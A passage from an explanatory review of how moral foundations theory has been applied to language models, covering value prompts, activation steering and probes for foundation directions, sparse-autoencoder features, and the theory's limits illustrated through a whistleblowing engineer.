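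The model's reasons did not reliably match its instructions either. It gave $100 in each of two sample conversations. With the fairness instruction, it talked about treating people equitably whatever their socioeconomic status. With the authority instruction, it talked about every child deserving to be safe, healthy and happy, and never mentioned traditional roles.

The experiment shows that one sentence can change both a model's questionnaire answers and a simulated decision, but not that raising a model's care score makes it more caring. DaVinci2 is also several generations old, and a current model might well respond differently to the same sentences.

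### Agreement with human judgements

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether describing a value system to a model helps it match the correct labels in four collections of moral problems. In the largest, the model decides whether a value supports or opposes an act. In one problem, the value is respect for life, the act is putting an injured animal out of its misery, and the expected answer is "oppose". In another collection, the model reads a person's self-description and predicts which of two actions that person chose. The other two cover duties and everyday rules, such as the rule against cutting in line.

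They paired each of four value systems with each of eight ethical theories and tested all 32 pairs on two fairly small models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo. Schwartz's ten values paired with care ethics, which stresses empathy and relationships, had the highest average accuracy, 62.73%. Moral foundations paired with deontology averaged 62.33%. One of the four collections tests deontology directly, which may have helped this pair.

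Only the winning pair went on to a larger test with 12 open models. It raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points compared with asking for a label alone. Asking for reasons without describing any values raised accuracy by 3.6 points, so the description added almost nothing. A prompt that told the models to break each problem into basic truths and reason from them raised accuracy by 7.3 points. That last figure may be unreliable because the prompt, as printed in the paper, includes the correct label. This may be a printing error, since models given the answer should have scored much higher.

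The paper reports no separate gain for moral foundations, and its detailed results don't show whether there was one, because their averages are probably not comparable with the 62.33% reported for moral foundations. Schwartz's values with care ethics average 65.8% in the detailed results, but 62.73% in the set that includes the moral foundations figure. In the detailed results, the two smaller models average 61.9% when they give only a label and 65.5% when they also give reasons. Compared with those averages, 62.33% would be a gain of 0.4 points or a loss of about 3.

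These tests are closer to decision-making than a questionnaire is, because the model has to judge particular cases. They can't show whether any one foundation guides its judgement, since every moral foundations prompt contained definitions of all six foundations and an ethical theory.

### Prompts that carry over to other tasks

Some researchers have tried to write prompts that also affect a model's behavior outside the questionnaire. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial elicitation" for the problem that a prompted model can imitate a trait in multiple-choice answers but not in more complex tasks. The IROTE method adds a short first-person "self-reflection" to the prompt, describing experiences and habits that fit the trait. It writes a separate self-reflection for each foundation.

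GPT-4o first drafts ten reflections. The model that will use the reflection then rewrites them over several rounds, and the program keeps the versions with the best score:

score = compactness + β × evocativeness

Compactness is high when the reflection keeps what the drafts have in common and drops the rest. Evocativeness is high when an evaluator can recognise the foundation in the model's responses. The number β controls the balance between them, and Bai and colleagues set it to 1.

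To estimate evocativeness, the program takes the logarithm of the evaluator's probability for each response and averages the results, giving more weight to responses the model is more likely to produce. Suppose one reflection leads to two equally likely responses, which the evaluator rates at 0.9 and 0.8 for care. The average logarithm is −0.16. If another reflection leads to ratings of 0.99 and 0.2, the average logarithm is −0.81. The program ranks the first reflection higher, because the logarithm heavily penalises a reflection that works on one question and fails on another.

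Bai and colleagues used the original MFQ to develop the reflections and the MFQ-2 to test them. They also gave the models story openings meant to lead them to violate a foundation, and scored the continuations. The table includes two competing methods. ICDPO selects the responses whose probability rises most when examples are added to the prompt, and EvoPrompt repeatedly varies a prompt and keeps the best versions.

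| Model | Method | MFQ-2 (higher is better) | Stories (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.99 | 72.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IROTE | 8.97 | 36.07 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 8.00 | 65.42 |
| Mistral-7B | ICDPO | 9.43 | 74.12 |
| Mistral-7B | IROTE | 9.23 | 33.80 |
| GPT-4o | None | 7.53 | 65.92 |
| GPT-4o | EvoPrompt | 9.56 | 45.66 |
| GPT-4o | IROTE | 9.31 | 47.08 |

Mistral-7B got its best score on the MFQ-2 questionnaire with ICDPO, but also its worst story score, worse even than with no method. Someone who looked only at the questionnaire would have chosen the wrong prompt. IROTE improved both scores on all three models, although EvoPrompt did slightly better on GPT-4o.

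This is good evidence that a prompt can affect more than questionnaire answers, but the task was to continue a story, not to make a decision. In one example, the sanctity reflection led Qwen2.5-7B to describe a work of art as an awe-inspiring divine creation. The passage clearly expresses sanctity, but the task did not require the model to trade sanctity off against anything else.

Each reflection also promotes a single foundation, so the tests do not show what a model would do when two foundations conflict, as they do for the soldier who deserts to nurse a stranger. A designer could test this by writing a set of such conflicts, predicting how each instruction should change the model's choices, and running the cases with several wordings of each instruction and with no instruction. If only one wording of the "care" instruction worked, it would be useful but would not provide a general way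 to make the model give more weight to care.

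## Foundations as directions inside a language model

Besides changing a language model's prompt, researchers can directly change the numbers that the model calculates as it processes text. They look for a pattern in those numbers that distinguishes texts about loyalty, for example, from other texts, then add more of that pattern and see whether the model's answers change. If this worked reliably, a designer could increase or decrease how much weight a model gives to loyalty without searching for the right wording for a prompt.

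Two studies have looked for such patterns in all the foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the patterns appear in 14 models and whether they affect questionnaire answers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the patterns for different foundations relate to one another in three models.

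### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. OLMo-2 1B, a small model, has 16 layers and 2,048 activations per token at each layer. Texts about loyalty may tend to share a combination of activations, though researchers don't expect any single activation to stand for loyalty.

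The simplest way to find such a combination is to subtract one average from another. At a given layer:

direction v = average activations for texts about the foundation − average activations for comparison texts, scaled to a length of one

To score a new text with activations h, a program projects it onto the direction:

projection = v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (5, 2) on care texts and (2, −2) on comparison texts. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the care direction (0.6, 0.8). A post with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and a post with activations (1, 0) scores 0.6.

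Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model is working:

new h = h + αv

With α = 2, the first post's activations become (5.2, 2.6) and its score rises from 3.2 to 5.2. The score always rises by exactly α, so researchers need to check the model's answers to see whether changing the activations affects its behavior.

A linear probe is another way to find a direction. This small classifier learns a threshold and one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is above the threshold for texts about the foundation and below it for other texts. The weights, scaled to a length of one, are the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson used both methods on the same sentences, the two directions for each foundation had a cosine of about 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

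Either kind of direction can mix several ideas together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to take the mixture apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations by combining a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. One sparse autoencoder in Yu and colleagues' work has about 131,000 features but uses only 64 for each token. Researchers guess what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

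### Testing the directions on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues built their directions from an expanded set of Clifford's vignettes, with about 200 for each of the five original foundations. They compared these with about 200 texts describing breaches of convention rather than morality. They then projected posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus onto each direction, using only posts that annotators had confidently given a single label.

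They measured the separation between two groups of scores as the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other, divided by the typical spread within a group. In the seven base models, which have learned only to predict text, the separation between posts about a foundation and non-moral posts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median separation across these models, at 0.39, and loyalty had the lowest, at 0.24.

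These separations are real but small. The median AUC was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, where guessing would give 0.5. The classifier Mformer scored at least 0.83, but on texts from the same sources as its training data. Yu and colleagues' test was harder because they derived the directions from one-sentence vignettes and tested them on Reddit posts. However, they reported only the best layer for each foundation and chose it using those same posts, which inflates the figures somewhat. At some other layers, posts about the foundation scored lower than non-moral ones.

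The directions reflect something about how people write on moral subjects, but a classifier is still the better choice for labeling comments.

### What post-training changes

Companies normally give a base model further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and answer in ways they consider acceptable. Yu and colleagues found the directions in all seven base models, so the directions can't come from post-training.

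Reblitz-Richardson's results agree. The research institute Ai2 has published copies of its OLMo-2 1B model saved at 37 points early in training. Probes for the foundations had 51% accuracy at the start, no better than chance, but reached about 97% after 5,000 training steps.

Post-training changed the directions differently in each model. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, the separation changed by at most 0.14 for any foundation. Post-training also made the directions more consistent across layers in both Llama models. The share of layers at which a direction pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

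A designer therefore can't assume that post-training strengthens a model's representation of care, or that a direction measured before a round of training still works afterwards.

### Adding a direction to change the answers

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added each one to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2. They tried seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of the activations at that layer. They calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the five ratings, much as Kirgis did.

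Across 14 models and five foundations, the score for the foundation rose almost in a straight line with the strength of the push in 68 of 70 cases. The exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B. Larger pushes can damage a model's general abilities, but within this range none of the 11 models tested for this lost more than 2.25 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge.

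The standard behind the figure of 68 out of 70 was not very demanding, so the figure is not strong evidence of nearly perfect control. Most smooth responses look like a straight line if the push is small enough. Yu and colleagues also tried every layer and, among those with a good straight-line fit, kept the one where the score rose most steeply. A random direction would raise the score at about half of the layers by chance, so many random directions might pass too. They did not report a comparison with random directions.

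The shifts were also small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 before post-training and 1.42 after it, so the strongest push, 0.2, moved the score by about 0.08 points in the base model and 0.28 in the post-trained one, on a scale from 1 to 5. The fairness score averaged equality and proportionality, so it can't show whether a push towards fairness strengthened one or the other.

A further test by Yu and colleagues is more convincing, because they chose the layer using the MFQ-2 answers and then tested the models on different questions. They pushed each model from authority towards care and gave it a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The theory predicts that this push will increase concern for other people's welfare and reduce concern for tradition and conformity. Of 84 results, 64 went in the predicted direction, but the results are not all independent, because one of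 the six measures is the average of two others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

The main test was also limited because it scored only the foundation that matched the direction. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) shows why this matters. Andersen and Dichas built a loyalty direction from a single pair of Norwegian sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added it to a small version of Google's Gemma 4. Scores on their questionnaire run from 6 to 36.

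| Foundation | No steering | Pushed towards loyalty | Pushed towards betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 |

The push towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but authority and purity rose even more, and care and fairness fell by almost 8 points. The push towards betrayal also raised loyalty slightly instead of lowering it. A rise in the loyalty score alone is therefore not enough to show that the push worked. Both pushes made the profile flatter, so the model's answers may just have depended less on the content of each question. This test doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' result, because its method was much cruder than theirs, with one pair of sentences and one fixed layer.

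Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose checking for this problem by comparing each direction with one built the same way for a rival theory. They made one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They added each direction to three models and scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how far they applied each theory. In the main experiment, the two directions had nearly the same effect, with an average difference reliably below a twelfth of a point. Telling the models in the prompt which theory to apply made a difference of three-quarters of a point to one point.

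The directions failed because they mostly contained a general request to apply some ethical theory. Xu and Sun built them from instructions, so foundation directions built from vignettes may do better. Reblitz-Richardson has some early evidence that they do. Adding a foundation's direction to OLMo-2 7B affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and the gap grew as the direction was added at greater strength. But this test also lacked random directions for comparison, and its largest effects came at strengths that moved the activations outside their usual range. A designer who wants a loyalty control should therefore check that the loyalty direction raises loyalty scores more than the authority direction does.

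### What the sparse features respond to

Yu and colleagues also looked for the features that make up each foundation direction. In four models, they took the ten features closest to each direction at every fourth layer. They gave GPT-5.1 the passages that activated each feature most strongly, from a sample of 50,000 web documents. GPT-5.1 described each feature and assigned it a foundation where it rated the evidence as strong. Five reviewers who knew the theory checked these labels and corrected about 8% of them.

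Some of the labels that survived are easy to accept, while others are puzzling.

| Foundation | What the feature responds to | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Graphic descriptions of suffering and atrocity | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |
| Care | Healthy food that is low in calories | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained |
| Care | Following procedures carefully for safe or effective training | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
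| Care | Commemorations of battles and achievements | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
| Fairness | The strength of evidence in studies | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |
| Authority | Mentions of assistants and their job titles | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |
| Sanctity | Health, immunity and freedom from disease | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |

The sample passage for the third row contains the phrase "quality of care" and recommends protective gear for gymnasts. "Care" can mean compassion, medical treatment or attention to detail. The feature may respond to all these senses, or GPT-5.1 may have assigned the label because of the word. Either way, a model is not necessarily kinder when this feature is more active. The moral dictionaries had a similar problem, because every use of "refuse" counted as a sign of authority.

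GPT-5.1 did not assign any feature to loyalty with high confidence, which leaves loyalty without any interpretable parts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of their document sample, which is possible.

When they steered with the ten closest features combined, MFQ-2 scores moved more than with the foundation direction itself in 17 of 20 cases. They take this as evidence that the features help produce the model's moral behaviour. But they selected those features for their closeness to the direction, so the combination should behave somewhat like it. Steering with all ten at once also can't show which ones changed the scores. Steering with the atrocity feature and the healthy food feature separately would be more informative.

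### What the six directions share

Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each original foundation and one for liberty. Each used 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and eight for testing. One sentence in each pair expressed the foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs based on human-written examples.

Every probe reached 100% accuracy at one or more layers of OLMo-2 1B. This result is not very impressive, because each test had only 16 sentences, and probes for six non-moral concepts, such as verb tense and topic, also reached 100%. Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the angles between the six directions. The cosines of these angles would be close to 1 if the model only detected moral content in general, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

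The average was about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The six non-moral directions averaged 0.013. The foundations are therefore mostly distinct in this model but have something in common that the non-moral concepts lack. This could be moral content in general, or it could be emotional intensity, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson leaves the question open and says probes for emotional but non-moral sentences could help settle it.

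The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects these numbers. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral kinds of text with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own matched set, the average cosine rose to 0.53 because all six directions then included whatever was peculiar to the shared set. A later replication with 30 of Clifford's original vignettes found an average of up to 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B, but it also used a shared neutral set, so the high figure may have little to do with morality.

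The replication also raises a more serious problem, which is that a designer who extracts "the authority direction" from two sets of texts may get two quite different directions. For each foundation, the direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction from the sentence pairs. Directions for different foundations from the same set of sentences were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Chance must explain some of the mismatch, because there were only five vignettes per foundation, but anyone who stores a direction should still store the texts it came from.

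### Dilemmas between two foundations

Reblitz-Richardson next tested whether a model represents a conflict between two foundations as a combination of their directions. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. Reblitz-Richardson then used a probe to find a direction for each type of dilemma by comparing the dilemmas with neutral sentences.

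In OLMo-2 1B, a dilemma's two foundations together explained about 12% of its direction on average. Two foundation directions explain that much if they are at right angles and each has a cosine of 0.24 with the dilemma's direction (0.24² + 0.24² ≈ 0.12). Pairs of foundations unrelated to the dilemma explained about 4%. The relevant foundations therefore do contribute, and in nearly equal amounts, but they leave about 88% of the direction unexplained.

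Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself, and that the model represents both moral claims without resolving the tension between them. The evidence for this is thin. The dilemmas read like short stories and the single-foundation sentences like plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis suggests that this difference in style accounts for some of the gap. The equal contributions may only mean that each dilemma mentions both foundations. And 12% is not especially low compared with the vignette test, where a foundation's direction from one set of texts explained less than 5% of the same foundation's direction from another set.

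Still, nobody should expect to predict how a model will handle the nurse's choice by adding its care direction to its authority direction.

### Whether the directions form two groups

Neither study found that models organize the foundations as the theory does, with care and fairness close together in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another.

Reblitz-Richardson placed liberty with care and fairness, which gives two groups of three. At a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was 0.265 between directions in the same group and 0.260 between directions in different groups. To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, Reblitz-Richardson compared the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two threes. There are only ten possible groupings, including the theory's, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.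 The result therefore doesn't prove that the groups are absent. But the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer of this model, so the test did not provide even weak evidence for it.

Yu and colleagues measured how well a direction built from two foundations' vignettes separated Reddit posts about those foundations. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, contrary to the theory, and sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12.

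The two studies seem to disagree about care and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson reports that these two foundations most often ended up in the same cluster, and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found that each tended to be separate from the other foundations. But in all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives full figures, care and sanctity are less similar to each other than the average pair of foundations. In the middle and final layers, they are also the two foundations least similar to the rest. They may have ended up together because neither fitted anywhere else, in which case the studies largely agree.

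People's questionnaire answers can show a very different pattern from the models. Among the 1,282 Norwegians whose answers Andersen and Dichas used for comparison, care and fairness correlated at 0.61 and the three binding foundations at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between the two groups were at most 0.37. This mismatch is unsurprising because the two methods measure different things. A correlation between loyalty and purity means that people who value one tend to value the other, whereas a small angle between their directions means that texts about them have similar effects on a model. The same people could value patriotism and chastity even if sentences about the two have little in common.

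### Whether the geometry supports moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues argue that the models separate moral content into several dimensions instead of a single scale of harm, and that this gives "computational support for pluralist frameworks" of human morality. They are arguing against Gray and Schein's account, in which every moral judgement is about harm.

The argument has some appeal because language models learn from a vast amount of writing about right and wrong, and nobody trained the base models to use five categories. If people treated every offence as a form of harm, their writing might reflect that, and the models might have a single direction for all five foundations.

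However, the researchers chose the five categories. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction for any two sets of texts that differ, so five labels will give five directions, and Curry's seven types of cooperation would presumably give seven. The harm account would also predict separate directions. A model would easily tell apart texts about burns, poisonings, insults, thefts and kidnappings, because they involve different objects and events, but nobody would conclude that harm is five things. Gray and Schein can accept that texts about treason differ from texts about incest and still claim that people condemn both for the same reason. They could even argue that the component Reblitz-Richardson's six directions share is harm, and no experiment so far rules this out.

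Leaving out the labels gives a better test of whether models divide morality this way by themselves. Reblitz-Richardson did this by clustering OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences. The best match between the clusters and the foundations scored 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The model contains enough information to tell the foundations apart, but they are not the main way its activations differ.

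The separation may look cleaner than it is because of where the texts came from. GPT-5 mini wrote about nine in ten of Yu and colleagues' vignettes. The prompt for emotional harm excluded threats, authority roles and conflict between groups, so the foundations were already separated before any model read the vignettes. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated the acts in them about as wrong as those in the originals. But the ratings didn't test whether people would independently sort the vignettes into the same five categories. The Reddit posts are a stronger check because people wrote them for their own purposes, and the separation there was much weaker. Even so, the posts were labeled by annotators trained to look for the foundations.

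In an appendix, Yu and colleagues caution that the way the foundations cluster in their models "should not be read as a direct test of MFT", and that it reflects the models' training rather than the origins of human morality. The same caution should apply to the finding that the foundations are separate. The results also don't support the theory's claim that the foundations are partly innate. If a base model can learn these categories from text, without having evolved to avoid parasites or keep a coalition together, a person might be able to learn them from other people.

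A fairer test of the two theories would need a prediction on which they disagree. Researchers could write pairs of texts that describe the same offence, with and without a clear victim, and measure whether adding the victim moves the activations in the same direction for disloyalty and impurity as it does for cruelty. A positive result would mainly show how people write about wrongdoing, so psychologists would still have to test whether people judge it the same way.

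## What the categories leave out

Near the start of their 2013 chapter, Graham and colleagues describe their project as "descriptive, not normative". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines morality in the normative sense as what actually is good or bad, and in the descriptive sense as what people judge to be good or bad. Moral foundations theory is about what people judge. Anyone who uses the foundations as an AI system's values wants the system to judge well, so they need an argument that gets from what people judge to be good to what actually is good.

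People rarely write that argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People's moral judgements rest on the foundations.
2. Software can represent the foundations.
3. So a system that weighs the foundations will make acceptable moral judgements.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) came close to making it in *DENEVIL*. They used the five foundations as a standard for testing 27 language models and concluded that most were "essentially misaligned".

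Suppose Nadia is an engineer at a company that makes train brakes. She discovers that her managers have falsified the safety tests, and she sends the real results to the government regulator without telling the managers.

### Learned triggers and fixed definitions

The first premise is true only in a loose sense. Graham and colleagues write that "the moral foundations are not the finished moralities", because people's judgements also depend on the triggers they have learned. A readiness to resent traitors doesn't determine whom Nadia's colleagues see as traitors. One who grew up in a town where the brake factory employs half the adults may have learned that taking the firm's problems to outsiders is treachery. Another, taught at engineering school that an engineer's first duty is to the public, may think keeping quiet was the treachery. Both reactions come from the loyalty foundation, and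 the two people could have the same loyalty score.

A designer who defines betrayal for a program has to leave out most of this learning. If the definition includes "reporting one's employer to outsiders", the program will apply the factory town's trigger everywhere. If it mentions only "harming one's group", the program has to guess which group is meant.

A richer format could fix much of this by storing many triggers for each foundation, along with the community each one comes from, when people there held it, and the evidence for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar idea, "thick models of value", which record why people hold a value and what it means in their social life. Some versions count a rule as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it. The paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

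With such records, a program could predict that the factory town will resent Nadia and that other engineers will admire her, but it would have no basis for siding with either. Edelman and colleagues point out the same difficulty with preferences. Some economists want to ignore choices that people make under the influence of addiction, but they first have to decide which circumstances disqualify a choice, and they can't learn that from a list of preferences. Similarly, a designer who has only a list of triggers can't work out which ones to respect.

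### Two opposed readings with the same labels

The second premise is that software can represent the foundations. Suppose two people post about Nadia's report. One is a colleague:

> "Out of spite, Nadia betrayed her team, defied her managers and put their jobs at risk."

The other is a passenger:

> "To save money, the managers betrayed the public, defied the regulator and put lives at risk."

Both posts describe a betrayal, a defiance of authority and a harm. A program that labels the virtue or vice side of each foundation would give both posts the labels betrayal, subversion and harm. This problem would remain even if every annotator agreed on all three labels for both posts. The posts differ in five ways that the labels don't record.

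| Field | Colleague's post | Passenger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Nadia | The managers |
| Victim | Her team | Passengers |
| Group owed loyalty | The team | The public |
| Legitimate authority | The managers | The regulator |
| Intention | Spite | Saving money |

Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser have already built a format with some of these fields in *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning* (2021). They started from 1,599 tweets by American politicians, each with one foundation label, and asked annotators to mark who played which role. For care, the roles are whoever needs care or suffers harm, whoever causes the harm and whoever provides the care. Two of their examples, both about Barack Obama's health care law, are labeled care/harm. In the conservative tweet, the law harms small businesses, and in the liberal one, it saves the lives of people who were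 already ill.

The roles separated the parties much better than the labels did. Roy and colleagues gave each label and role a partisan score, positive if the left used it more and negative if the right did. For tweets about the health care law, the care/harm label scored 2.2. The law in the role of providing care scored 5.6, and the law in the role of causing harm scored −5.7.

The format would also distinguish the two posts about Nadia, though not completely, since it has no field for intention. Annotators also could give each phrase only one role, so they couldn't mark Nadia as both loyal and disloyal in a sentence that called her both. Gray and Schein's harm account, which *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) presents as an alternative to moral foundations theory, would provide fields for agent, intention and victim, but none for the group or for legitimacy.

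### Loyalty to whom, and whose authority

Psychologists have usually described whistleblowing as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 people how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who preferred fairness to loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). But neither their fairness score nor their loyalty score, from six MFQ questions, predicted their willingness on its own. A study of 83 people could miss a weak link, but the result suggests that Nadia's loyalty score alone would not predict well what she will do.

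In a second experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to report the same offences. The average was 4.98 after the fairness essay and 4.47 after the loyalty essay, and most of the difference came from offenders close to the respondent. For a family member, the averages were 4.44 and 3.56. For a stranger they were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference that could easily be chance. How much loyalty matters therefore depends on who the offender is, and a loyalty score contains no information about that.

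van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, argue that many whistleblowers face a conflict within loyalty itself. They quote Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee who leaked a memo about politicians' misuse of the site, and who felt torn between the company and "the world as a whole". In three studies with 929 people in total, they looked at how abstractly people think. In the first, participants could report a fellow online worker whose survey answers were plainly dishonest, after learning that letting such answers through would reflect badly on all the site's workers. Across the studies, people who thought more abstractly were more likely to report, particularly when loyalty was on their minds. The researchers' explanation is that abstract thinking draws attention to the larger group. The third study supports this, but it only measured correlations.

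If they are right, a strong sense of loyalty could push Nadia in either direction. In a newspaper article about their experiments, Waytz and colleagues suggested that people who value loyalty might accept whistleblowing if someone presented it as "larger loyalty" to the greater good.

A weighted sum handles conflicting loyalties badly. Suppose a programmer scores Nadia's report −0.6 for loyalty to her firm and 0.6 for loyalty to the public. With only one loyalty field, these cancel to 0, the same score as an act that has nothing to do with loyalty. The program would then ignore how much anyone values loyalty, in a case that is largely about loyalty. Separate fields for the firm and the public would fix this, but the programmer would still have to decide how much loyalty each is owed, which the theory doesn't specify.

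Authority has the same problem. Nadia's boss wants the results kept secret, but a regulator's rules require the company to disclose them. The authority foundation could explain why someone defers to either. Roy and colleagues' format has roles for "justified authority" and "failing authority", so a program could record that the passenger regards the regulator as justified and the managers as failing. But this is the passenger's opinion. Whether the managers had any right to demand silence is a question for law and political philosophy, and someone has to answer it before a program can store the answer.

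Even a complete record is useful only if a system's decisions depend on it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this with nine frontier models in three scenarios. In one, which is close to Nadia's, an AI agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In some versions the manager has approved, so everyone involved wants the same thing, and in others the danger no longer requires immediate action. The researchers wrote each version in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same.

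A sensible agent should respond to the manager's approval and ignore the wording. None of the nine models behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and rewording alone changed a model's rate of action by as much as 99 percentage points. A designer who adds a legitimacy field to a prompt therefore needs to check that the decision depends on the field's value rather than the phrasing.

### From a quick feeling to an explicit calculation

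When Nadia's colleague sees her in the canteen the next morning, he feels a flash of anger before he has thought of a reason. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) illustrates this kind of reaction with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say at once that it was wrong, and many still say so after remembering that the story rules out inbreeding and emotional harm. Haidt also describes an earlier study of offensive but harmless acts, in which people's feelings predicted their judgements better than their claims about harm did.

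A program that labels an act wrong only when it can find a reason would not label Julie and Mark's incest wrong. To match most people's judgment, it would need a rule against incest regardless of the consequences, or it would have to invent a harm.

Developers have replaced the feeling with a series of steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, train small models to correct offensive replies in a conversation. For replies without obvious slurs, their method has five steps:

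1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out the consequences of those actions.
3. Explain which foundations are involved.
4. Explain why the reply agrees or disagrees with those foundations.
5. If it disagrees, revise it.

In tests on biased, toxic and manipulative text, this method corrected more replies than the others tested. Its steps also leave a written explanation that a person can check. But an existing language model wrote the training examples. It was given both the relevant foundations and the correct judgement and asked to explain them, so it didn't have to reason from the foundations to a verdict. Haidt thinks people also reach a verdict before finding reasons for it, but their verdict comes from a feeling, which the model did not have.

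A richer format could record that feeling, with an entry for Nadia's colleague such as "anger at a traitor, 4 out of 5, unchanged after he learned about the fraud". This would help a program predict whether he will speak to her again. But the program would still have nothing that works like his anger, which makes him notice a betrayal nobody asked him about and want to do something about it.

Whether that matters is a moral question, and Haidt's paper gives a reason to welcome the loss. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about poor or even "disastrous consequences" in public policy, public health and injury law. A regulator deciding whether to recall the brakes should estimate the risk of an accident and pay little attention to how angry people at the factory are, but a friend comforting Nadia after she loses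 her job probably shouldn't calculate at all. Moral foundations theory explains where the anger comes from, but people have to decide on other grounds when to trust that anger.

### When a label looks like a verdict

Suppose a journalist condemns a firm's employees by writing, "Loyalty kept the test results secret for two years." A program might reasonably label the sentence as loyalty on the virtue side, because the employees did stand by their firm. Counting that label in the employees' favour would be an error, because it marks the presence of loyalty, not the journalist's approval.

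This loss is the easiest to repair. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday moral rules in which annotators recorded 12 attributes of people's judgements. The collection has separate fields for whether an act is good or bad, which foundations it involves, how much cultural pressure there is and whether it is legal. A similar format could record Nadia's report as disloyal to her firm, unpopular with her colleagues, legal and good.

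The word "good" in that record is still an annotator's opinion. Duan and colleagues' test of 27 models shows how much depends on such opinions. They tested the models against 522 specific principles, taken from earlier collections and sorted by foundation, rather than against fairness in general, which would have been impossible. One of the fairness principles was not to discriminate by nationality. That principle is already a moral judgment, and the label "fairness" only categorises it. Someone could just as easily sort a principle in favour of discrimination under loyalty.

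### What people condemn and what is wrong

Even if a program had all these fields and someone had filled them in accurately, the argument for using the foundations would still need the premise that the judgements people base on them are acceptable.

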